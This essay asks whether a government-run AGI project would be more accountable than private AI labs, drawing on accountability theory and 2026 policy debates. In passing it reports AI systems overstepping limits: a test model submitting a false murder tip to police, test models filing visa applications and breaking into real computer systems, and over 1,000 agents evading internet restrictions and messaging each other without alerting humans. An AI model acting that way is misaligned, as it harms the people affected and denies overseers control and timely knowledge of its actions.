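# Would a Nationalized AGI Project Be More Accountable Than Private AI Labs?

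## What nationalization would mean

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company or industry to government ownership or direct government control. American politicians, researchers and commentators have proposed it, in stronger and weaker forms, for the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters argue that because AI has such large effects on work and security, its developers should be accountable to the public, which acts through elected government. Opponents reply that a government program, particularly a secret one, could be accountable to fewer people than a company is.

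The most far-reaching proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. Some writers define it more strictly. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how to reduce the risks of a government program, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) uses the term for AI that equals or surpasses humans in every cognitive area.

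Frontier labs, the companies closest to building AGI, include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. A lab trains a model by running vast amounts of data through specialized chips, which produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Whether a lab trains a more capable model, and when and to whom it releases that model, therefore matter a great deal to everyone else. In late 2026, the directors and executives of private companies make both decisions, although the federal government has begun to intervene in decisions about release.

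A government program would probably operate under classification, the legal system that restricts access to national security information. Officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To see it, a person must have a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know" that particular information for their work. A Top Secret clearance does not by itself entitle a satellite engineer to read classified information about submarines. The most sensitive programs also keep their own lists of approved people. Anyone who discloses classified information without permission can lose their clearance, and usually their job with it, and may face prosecution. Employees of private contractors can hold clearances too,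 so classification can also apply to work inside a company.

### From regulation to a state-run project

Governments can control a lab to very different degrees. The table runs roughly from least to most government control.

| Arrangement | Who hires the staff | Who decides on training and release | Who owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The company | The company, within legal limits | The company |
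| Procurement contract | The company | The company; the agency decides only on its own use, within the contract | Usually the company, which licenses it to the agency |
| Compelled order | The company | The company, except where the order overrides it | The company |
| Minority equity | The company | The company's directors; the government has at most a minority of the votes | The company, of which the government owns a part |
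| Majority ownership | The company, under directors whom the government can choose | Those directors and their executives | The company, which the government controls |
| Single state-run project | The government or its contractors | Government officials | The government |

Regulation leaves a company in place and imposes duties on what it does. The federal government has regulated frontier models sparingly. A 2023 executive order required companies training models above a set amount of computing to notify the government, describe their precautions and share safety test results. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, the order never required any specific test, and it was reversed in January 2025. In July 2026 companies could still choose whether to submit new models for government review, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a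 stake*.

Under a procurement contract, the government is a customer. An agency can write security conditions into the contract or switch to another supplier, but it has no say over what the lab sells to others. The lab can also set conditions, and a dispute over such limits led the Pentagon to threaten to compel Anthropic.

Compelled orders go further, because the company cannot decline. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards, and later lifted them. The order was meant to keep the technology from foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by suspending all access to the models. Days later, OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model after a request from the administration. Commerce Secretary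 Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release it without approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose access to its own market, so it had good reason to treat the request as an order.

The government can become a part owner of a company by taking equity. In August 2025, the US government converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into 9.9% of the company's stock. A stake above half normally gives the government enough votes to elect the board, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive. But a majority owner may choose not to use this control. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury held about 61% of the new company, but the government said it would stay out of day-to-day management.

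The most extreme form of nationalization is a single project under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could create one without buying any company. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept contracts that national defense requires, and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. Read literally, it might let the government reserve so many chips for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The labs would keep their names and shareholders but could no longer do their main work. Whether the courts would permit this without new legislation is contested.

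A nationalized AGI project would not have to employ its own scientists. In the Manhattan Project, the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory and the chemical company DuPont built and operated plutonium plants. It was a government project because the government directed the work and owned the product.

*Soft nationalization* falls in the middle of the range. It is a process in which the government gains control over frontier labs step by step as its security concerns grow. The researchers who introduced the term list thirteen kinds of policy lever, including monitoring of daily operations, vetting of customers, restrictions on staff, limits on computing power, shareholdings and special taxes. In their view, the government could meet nearly all its security needs by combining these, and would take full ownership only as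 a last resort. Google's and Meta's labs are part of much larger businesses, and any attempt to take the labs away would meet heavy legal and political resistance.

Critics of that forecast think it treats AI as an ordinary technology. They argue that a government seriously alarmed about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles, or would acquire so many means of control that the result would be nationalization in all but name. The two sides disagree about how alarmed the government will become, but both accept that its control can grow a long way before it takes ownership.

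### How the idea became a live proposal

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, recommended the strongest version of nationalization in 2024. Its annual report, which Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission can only make recommendations, and two years later the frontier labs remain private companies. The program's stated purpose was to win a race. This matters for accountability because a program that Congress designed for speed might not be easy for Congress or the public to restrain.

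The proposals of 2026 began as ways to share the money from AI. Altman first pitched a government stake in early 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. In June Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont adopted the idea of public shares and added voting rights. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would impose a one-time tax, payable in newly issued stock, on companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then hold half the total. The same rule would apply to each class of stock, including any with extra votes, and later share issues would be taxed in stock too. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

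A new seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would choose its members from lists from congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals ahead of the company's financial interests without being sued for it, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders telling reporters, "The decisions they make will be accountable to the public." With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a measure that needs a majority but would be one vote short of passing it alone, although in a company with scattered shareholders it would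 usually prevail.

The bill drew quick opposition. David Sacks, the White House's former "AI czar", called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, lists no later action and no other sponsor. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

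President Trump favored something much smaller. In early June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he would meet AI companies to discuss it. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) described a voluntary scheme in which companies would donate shares, with industry estimates between 1% and 5%. His cabinet had not settled where the shares would go. *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Trump had ordered a plan for such a fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News found that none existed in June 2026.

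On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company and had proposed that other American labs do the same. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). A March funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. The published accounts of these talks, from June and July, describe no signed agreement, and there are no public reports of a frontier lab handing over shares.

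In November, after the talks had ended, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to seize the companies outright, at a price of "$20 and bus fare". In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) complained that readers had read his earlier column as a call to rescue the companies with public money. Their mistake is understandable, since the federal government has usually bought stakes in companies to save them. Seizure at Ackerman's price would conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Sanders's bill avoids a purchase by using the taxing power, but it is unclear whether courts would accept a levy of half a company as a tax.

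### Money without control

A share of stock carries financial rights and voting rights. The financial rights entitle the shareholder to a portion of any dividends and of the sale price if the company is acquired. The votes are mainly for electing the board. Neither lets a shareholder postpone a training run or forbid a release, because the directors and the executives they appoint make those decisions. A shareholder with 5% can rarely elect a director against the wishes of the others. A passive shareholder does not try to steer the company at all, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* describes the government's Intel holding as passive.

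The uses that officials and OpenAI discussed for an AI stake, household accounts or a fund, were also financial. Sanders's office expects his fund to hold $7 trillion in stock and pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 per person. But even that money is uncertain, because the fund could not sell its shares. The cash would have to come from dividends, and Sanders conceded that many AI companies do not yet make a profit.

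The government has controlled AI labs without owning any part of them. In June 2026 it held no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, but it still forced one to restrict its best models and persuaded the other to wait. Ownership might even weaken that control, because a government that gains when a lab's share price rises has a reason to regulate the lab gently. The Next Web interpreted OpenAI's offer of shares as a way to protect the company from greater public control, such as the Sanders plan. Sanders argued for going further than Altman on the grounds that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", and his bill tries to provide that ability through votes, board seats and a legal duty to consider more than profit.

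### Accountable to whom, for what, and compared with what

"More accountable" is ambiguous unless it specifies who must answer to whom, and for what. A lab's chief executive answers to a board and, less directly, to investors and courts. The head of a federal program would answer to the president, to committees of Congress and, through them, to voters. A company might give its shareholders a detailed account of its spending but tell them almost nothing about a dangerous capability found in testing. A secret program might promptly report the same capability to a few cleared officials but never tell the public that the model exists. The decisions at stake include whether to train a more powerful system, how to guard its weights, when to release it, and what its owner may do with it, including to the country's own citizens.

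Comparing an idealized version of one arrangement with the real version of the other can settle the answer in advance, whether the ideal is a public agency with diligent overseers or a company under strict law. A fair comparison uses conditions as of late 2026 for both. Private labs have commercial motives and face lawsuits, some regulation and occasional government orders. A federal AGI program would be run by the national security bureaucracy under the secrecy and oversight rules that now govern classified work. The question is whether the people running that program would have to explain their decisions more fully than the labs' executives do, to someone with the power to stop them.

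## What accountability means and how to compare it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be a person or an organization, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a supervisor or a journalist, or an institution, such as a court, a legislature or an audit office.

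Giving an account usually has three stages: informing, questioning and consequences. The actor first tells the forum what it did and why. The forum then asks for more evidence or disputes whether the conduct was proper. Finally, the forum reaches a judgment and may reward or punish the actor. Scholars disagree about whether this last stage is essential. Bovens thinks it is, because an actor that risks nothing is only supplying information. But the consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and another body can impose them. For example, an audit office usually cannot stop the waste it finds, so it reports to a legislature that can put pressure on the minister in charge.

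This definition excludes several things that people often call accountability. A lab that publishes safety reports is transparent, but it is accountable only if some body examines the reports and can act on them. A lab that surveys the public before deciding how its model should behave has consulted people, but consultation isn't accountability either. Control is more closely related, since accountability is one way to control an actor, but an order can direct conduct without requiring any explanation. The Commerce Department controlled Anthropic when it restricted two of the company's models in June 2026. Whether that made anyone more accountable depends on whether Anthropic had to justify its safeguards and whether the department had to justify its order.

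The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw (2006), in *Accountability and Institutional Design*, breaks an accountability relationship into six questions: who answers, to whom, about what, through what process, by what standard, and with what effect. "The company answers to its shareholders" covers only the first two. In a typical American corporation, the directors answer to the shareholders about how they run the business, through elections and lawsuits. The standard is loyalty and reasonable care, and directors who fall short can lose their seats or, less often, pay damages. None of this helps a stranger injured by the company's product, who needs a different process (an injury lawsuit), a different standard and a different remedy. "The agency answers to the voters" leaves the same four questions open.

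### Who can demand an explanation

Bovens sorts the forums that public bodies face into five types:

- **Political:** voters, elected representatives and parties, with the media as an informal addition.
- **Legal:** courts, which judge conduct against detailed rules.
- **Administrative:** auditors, inspectors and other supervisors outside the ordinary chain of command.
- **Professional:** fellow practitioners, who can discipline a doctor, for example, through a medical board.
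- **Social:** clients, charities, interest groups and the wider public.

AI developers would face some of these forums under either form of ownership. Professional accountability is weak in both cases because AI researchers need no license that could be revoked. Bovens also doubts that many social forums provide full accountability, since interest groups often have no power to judge or punish.

The two arrangements differ most in political accountability. Voters delegate power to Congress and the president, who delegate it to the head of an agency, who delegates it to staff. At each step, those who receive power answer to those who delegated it. The director of a federal AGI program would be part of this chain, but a lab's chief executive is not.

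*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) contrasts a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who gave them power, with a participation model, in which they answer to those affected by their actions. A mayor answers to much the same people under either model, but a private lab does not. Its directors get their power from investors, but the lab's decisions also affect workers, rival countries and people who have never used its products. A federal project would close part of this gap because its power would come from American voters, who are also among the people it would most affect, though people in other countries would still have no vote.

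Grant and Keohane also list seven mechanisms of accountability. They devised the list for international politics, but it fits AI developers well. The table shows how each mechanism applies to a classified federal project and a private lab, and the stage at which it is most likely to fail.

| Mechanism | In a government project | In a private lab | Weakest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: superiors over subordinates | The president can dismiss the agency's head, who can discipline staff | The board can dismiss the chief executive, who can dismiss staff | Informing, in both: superiors rely on subordinates to report bad news |
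| Supervisory: one organization over another | Committees of Congress and an inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, review the program | Regulators review particular activities, such as exports or sales of stock | Project: consequences, since an inspector general can only recommend. Lab: informing, since required reports cover few events |
| Fiscal: funders over recipients | Congress votes the budget | Investors and lenders can refuse more money | Questioning, in both: few members can study a secret budget, and investors ask mainly about returns |
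| Legal: courts | Courts apply the Constitution and the statutes that govern agencies | Courts apply contract, injury, consumer and corporate law | Informing, in both: people must know that something harmed them before they can sue |
| Market: buyers, workers and investors | Very little, although staff can quit | Customers, staff and investors can leave | Questioning: people can leave without ever getting an explanation |
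| Peer: equivalent organizations | Scientists with clearances at other agencies and national laboratories | Other labs, outside evaluators and academics | Consequences, in both: peers can criticize but seldom punish |
| Public reputation | The press and voters | The press, users and potential recruits | Project: informing, because of classification. Lab: consequences, if users stay anyway |

Classification would weaken several of the project's mechanisms at once, because courts, voters and most members of Congress need information to act. The lab's weaknesses have more varied causes, so no single reform would remove them. But the number of mechanisms does not determine which arrangement is more accountable, because one forum that can complete all three stages may restrain an actor more than six that cannot.

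### How NASA answered to the wrong people

Accountability mechanisms can also compete, as Barbara Romzek and Melvin Dubnick argued in *Accountability in the Public Sector* (1987), a study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They view accountability as how an agency manages people's conflicting expectations of it, and they distinguish four kinds. Bureaucratic accountability relies on supervisors and internal rules, and legal accountability on obligations that outsiders can enforce. Professional accountability means deferring to experts inside the agency. Political accountability means responding to outside constituencies such as Congress and the White House.

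In its early years, NASA relied heavily on its engineers' judgment. After the Moon landings its budget shrank, and it won support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights. Romzek and Dubnick argue that political and bureaucratic accountability then displaced professional accountability, with staff answering to managers who were responsible for meeting a schedule.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would not close properly in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled their engineers. According to the presidential commission that investigated, the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original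 recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA had forums, including congressional committees, an inspector general and a press corps that followed its launches. But its process for getting a technical warning to someone with the authority to stop the flight failed. A federal AGI program under orders to beat China could have the same problem, and so could a private lab that has promised its investors a release date.

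The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage to the seals as normal over several years of successful flights. If so, deferring more to the engineers might not have been enough, and the program also needed scrutiny from people who did not share its habits. Such people are harder to find for a classified program, because each must have a security clearance and a need to know.

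### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident in 2026 shows how the three stages work for a private lab. On July 18, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, and the model filled in the tip form.

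Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reproduces part of the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police website's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

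#### Who learned of it

For more than two months, apparently nobody who could act knew what had happened. The anonymous message was in the police's spam records, and they had no reason to think a machine had written it. Anthropic had a record of the test but didn't discover the problem until late September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the tip. Anthropic told the White House and published a report two days later, and the police objected to the delay in notifying them.

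The informing stage therefore depended on Anthropic searching its own files and choosing to disclose what it found. California's 2025 law on frontier models required developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a discarded web form was very unlikely to qualify. The federal approach had been voluntary, at least in name, until October 9, when the leaders of a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must report and correct such incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print the statement, in which the leaders call reporting "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

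An outside forum can also make a company search harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting records to share with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of cybersecurity test transcripts that a scan earlier in the summer had missed. That scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems. The missed set contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to some 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

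If a federal agency had run the July test, the police might never have learned who sent the tip. If the model was classified, an employee who called the police in Philadelphia to explain could have been disclosing secrets without permission. The agency could still have told the White House, its inspector general and the relevant committees of Congress. An unclassified federal laboratory would have had much less reason to stay silent. The tip might also never have gone out, because classified networks have no direct connection to the public internet. That would be a real safety advantage, but it is a form of prevention rather than accountability.

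#### Who could ask questions

According to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), Philadelphia police officials met with Anthropic's representatives. The meeting gave the police a chance to question the company, but they could not make it open its training records without going to court. The White House was in a stronger position. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organizations and the public.

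Anthropic gave the public a partial account. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of misbehavior but did not name the organizations involved. Anthropic explained that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that they had asked not to be named. Philadelphia's police identified themselves publicly. In another case, a State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anyone who wanted to question Anthropic about the other government websites would first have had to find out which ones they were.

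A city has less leverage over a federal agency. State courts generally cannot enforce a subpoena against one, so Philadelphia would have had to rely on the agency's cooperation or go to federal court. Members of Congress could question either the agency's director or the chief executive of a private lab, but the director has a stronger reason to answer because Congress decides the agency's budget.

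#### Who could punish it

News reports from the following days mention no fine, criminal charge or lawsuit. Pennsylvania law punishes people who knowingly pretend to have information about a crime, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it. There was also little damage for a lawsuit to compensate. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification but, as Curi and colleagues point out, it specified no penalty. The administration did have ways to hurt the company, as its export controls in June had shown. Anthropic also suffered bad publicity, which counts as an informal consequence in Bovens's scheme.

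A federal agency would face different penalties. The president could dismiss its director, and Congress could cut its funding. Outsiders would have less power to punish it. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims about policy judgments or based on misrepresentation. State prosecutors can rarely convict federal employees for acts within their official duties. If the agency's superiors considered the tip trivial, or wanted to keep it quiet, Philadelphia would have had few ways to challenge them.

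The incident did almost no harm, so it is weak evidence of how any forum would respond to a disaster. It is better evidence about routine failures. Outsiders could probably learn about this one and question the private lab more easily than they could have with a classified agency. Either organization would have controlled the first step, because only the developer had the records linking the tip to a model.

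### Good conduct without accountability

Anthropic's disclosure was arguably good behavior. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates accountability as a virtue (a willingness to act openly and fairly) from accountability as a mechanism (an arrangement through which others can hold an actor to account). A company can have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism. If its managers change, or a disclosure threatens a large contract, outsiders who relied on the virtue have no means of holding the company to account. The same is true of a conscientious program director in government.

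Competence is also separate from accountability. A skilled team might build a safe model in secret and answer to nobody, and a heavily supervised agency can still fail, as NASA did. Legitimacy concerns whether an actor has the right to hold power. An elected government has a stronger claim than a company's founders to decide how the country uses AGI, but officials with the right to decide may still avoid explaining their decisions. Bovens sees legitimacy as partly a result of accountability, because people accept authority more readily when they can question it.

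Bovens (2007) proposes three tests of whether an accountability arrangement works. It passes the first, popular control, if voters and their representatives can monitor officials and change what they do. It passes the second, preventing abuse, if forums have enough power to investigate, and strong enough penalties, to deter misconduct. It passes the third, learning, if criticism leads to better performance.

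The Philadelphia case scores best on learning. Anthropic had seen its models wrongly submit forms in two public tests and during internal use. It abandoned some public tests, moved others offline and built a tool to block such actions. When the company tried the tool on the cases in its report, it blocked all of them. Popular control was weaker because elected officials heard about the events only after they were over. The case offers little evidence about abuse because the tip was an accident.

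The tests can conflict. Strict rules against corruption may make an agency slow to learn, and a court that protects rights may overrule an elected legislature. A classified project might learn efficiently from its mistakes while voters don't know it makes any. People who disagree about nationalization may therefore agree on the facts but weigh the three tests differently.

Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, apply this theory to AI and add two conditions: the actor must recognize the forum's authority, and the actor's power must have limits. A developer whose system is vital to national defense might meet neither condition, whether the developer is public or private. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, examine the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute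 to an outcome that it is hard to tell who should answer for it. One group may collect the data for a model, another train it and a third write the instructions for a test. It is then tempting to blame the computer, as headline writers did over Claude's false tip, although people wrote the instructions, which did not mention forms.

Bovens describes a corresponding problem of many eyes, in which an organization answers to several forums that apply different standards and may reach different verdicts. The organization can play one forum against another, or tell each that the matter belongs to someone else. Forums can also divide the stages of accountability so that none of them can complete the process. In October 2026, the Philadelphia police knew what had happened to them but could do little about it. The White House could have punished Anthropic but had not specified how, and the public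 could not ask about websites that nobody had named. Divided forums can still hold an organization accountable if each passes what it knows to the next, as an auditor does by reporting to a legislature. Secrecy rules can block that exchange inside a government, and a company can block it by treating its records as trade secrets.

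## The case for a government project

The argument for putting AGI in the government's hands starts from the power that AGI would confer. It has four steps:

1. AGI would give whoever controls it power of a kind that only states should hold, including military power.
2. People who hold such power should answer to those who are subject to it.
3. In the United States, only the government does. Voters can remove its leaders, voters' representatives decide its budget, and the Constitution limits what it may do.
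4. The government should therefore hold that power.

The case for a government project depends on who can remove leaders and why. It doesn't assume that officials are wiser or kinder than chief executives. Voters can reject a president for any reason, while a board may keep a chief executive whom the public detests as long as the company does well.

### Power that belongs to states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. Because democracies put elected governments in command of their armed forces, he considered it radical to leave superintelligence with a company, and he asked readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. A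 chief executive might even be able to overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them.

In October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. A company that did this would be using force against its competitors, which no private business may lawfully do.

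The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, because the dangerous uses of a general-purpose AI model are harder to separate from the civilian ones. A government can keep the bombs and let companies run the reactors. Aschenbrenner expected a similar division for AI, with companies free to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed. But the same model can help a bank or a thief find flaws in the bank's software. The argument for public control is therefore stronger for the most capable models than for the whole industry.

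### A chain of command

Aschenbrenner wanted a "sane chain of command" for superintelligence instead of "random CEOs" or nonprofit boards. He called his reasoning Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. The US military could already seize power, but elections, courts, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have prevented that for more than two centuries. He wrote that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and took him back five days later.

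Aschenbrenner imagined the labs merging, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the government and the large cloud computing companies, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. Congress would have to approve the money. In a footnote he noted that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, and he suggested that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials.

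This chain of command would end with elected officials, but the public would see little of it. Aschenbrenner expected the researchers to move to a secure location and the crucial decisions to take place in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information. He also admitted that "scarcely any attention" had gone into how the checks and balances would work. A year later, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI took up part of that problem in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses the project's chain of command separately from its ownership.

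Aschenbrenner described his main claim as a prediction that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the essay with events up to May 2026. Most of its technical forecasts were doing well, but the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create a project. Some of the deadlines have not passed yet. A failed forecast would remove one reason for accepting a flawed project, which is that some version is coming anyway, but it would not show that a government project is a bad idea.

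### Sovereignty and the Defense Production Act

Ackerman reaches a similar conclusion from the left. He argues that a few very rich people control what they themselves describe as a strategic resource, and that only the state is powerful enough to take it from them. He made this argument in his newsletter, Forever Wars, in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (2025), and again in a column for the news site Zeteo, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). When he republished the column, he called control of AI "a sovereignty question". Sovereignty is the final authority to decide within a country. He thinks that if a company can decide whether to build something that might kill large numbers of people, the public has already lost part of that authority.

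The column's main evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. As Ackerman describes it, regulators could block the release of a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause at least $1 billion in damage. He treats the thresholds as permission to cause any lesser harm. That is unfair, since ordinary criminal and injury law would still apply below them. But he has a point about accountability, because Anthropic was helping to write the rules under which it would be held to account. He also complains that most people "have no visibility into the labs" and can't tell whether warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to impress investors.

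Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act against the AI labs. He expects the AI boom to collapse and the labs to ask for rescue. The government could then dictate contracts on nearly confiscatory terms, or put the labs into receivership, while the military took over operating their data centers. The owners would have to go to court to reverse these measures after the fact.

Ackerman acknowledges legal obstacles to his plan. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry during a labor dispute, and in 1953 Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman hopes that judges will defer to claims of national security, as they often did during the War on Terror, and that a threat to add justices to the Supreme Court might persuade it to abandon *Youngstown*. This undermines the case for government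 control, because one reason to trust the government with AGI is that courts can stop a president, and Ackerman's plan works best if they don't.

### A public veto

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to be able to stop AI companies from doing harm. In a June 2026 opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he asked whether "a handful of billionaires" should determine humanity's future "with virtually no democratic input". He argued that public votes and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". When he introduced the bill, his office quoted him in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* as saying that Americans must be able to "slow it down".

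Sanders has since gone further. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), published in September, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and none alerted a human. Later that month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, 2026, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). In a December speech, he also asked Congress to pause the development of advanced AI (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

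Sanders therefore accepts that private companies should not hold this power, but he is not asking the government to build superintelligence instead. His position shows that the four-step argument assumes somebody must hold the power. Aschenbrenner assumes this because he thinks China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. Someone who thinks governments could agree to stop, or that a national ban is worthwhile even without an agreement, can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

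### Altman's deference

Even Sam Altman, who runs a private lab, remarked in 2026 that it might be better for AGI to be a government project. He was answering questions on X about OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as "terrified" of a world in which AI companies act as if they have more power than the government. In Semafor's account, he believes that a democratically elected government should prevail over unelected companies, whereas Anthropic sees a moral duty to resist the government when it conflicts with the company's mission.

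Altman's deference had limits. In the same session, he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". A company that would refuse a lawful request based on its own reading of the Constitution is still a check on the government. In a government project, an official would have to make that refusal, and the president might be able to dismiss that official.

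Altman's views are useful because he knows how much discretion a lab's chief executive has. They are weaker evidence that he would give up that discretion, and the 5% stake that OpenAI later discussed would not require him to.

### Claims that travel with accountability

Supporters of nationalization often combine several arguments. Aschenbrenner gives at least as much space to security as to the chain of command, and believes the threat of Chinese espionage alone would justify a government project. He also argues that only the government could win the race with authoritarian states, and that competing startups would neglect safety. He thinks regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

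Each of these claims could be true of a project that answered to nobody, and some describe conditions that conflict with accountability. Constant monitoring of researchers might prevent theft, but it would also make them afraid to speak to outsiders. A race leaves little time for questions from Congress. Aschenbrenner himself was "not confident" that a government project would handle the safety problems competently.

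The claim that the public deserves a share of the money is also separate from the argument from public power. Sanders argues that companies built AI from humanity's books, art and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the public built AI and should own it. A yearly payment to the public could satisfy the demand for a share of the money while leaving the executives in charge. The argument from public power would be just as strong if a lab had paid for all its training data.

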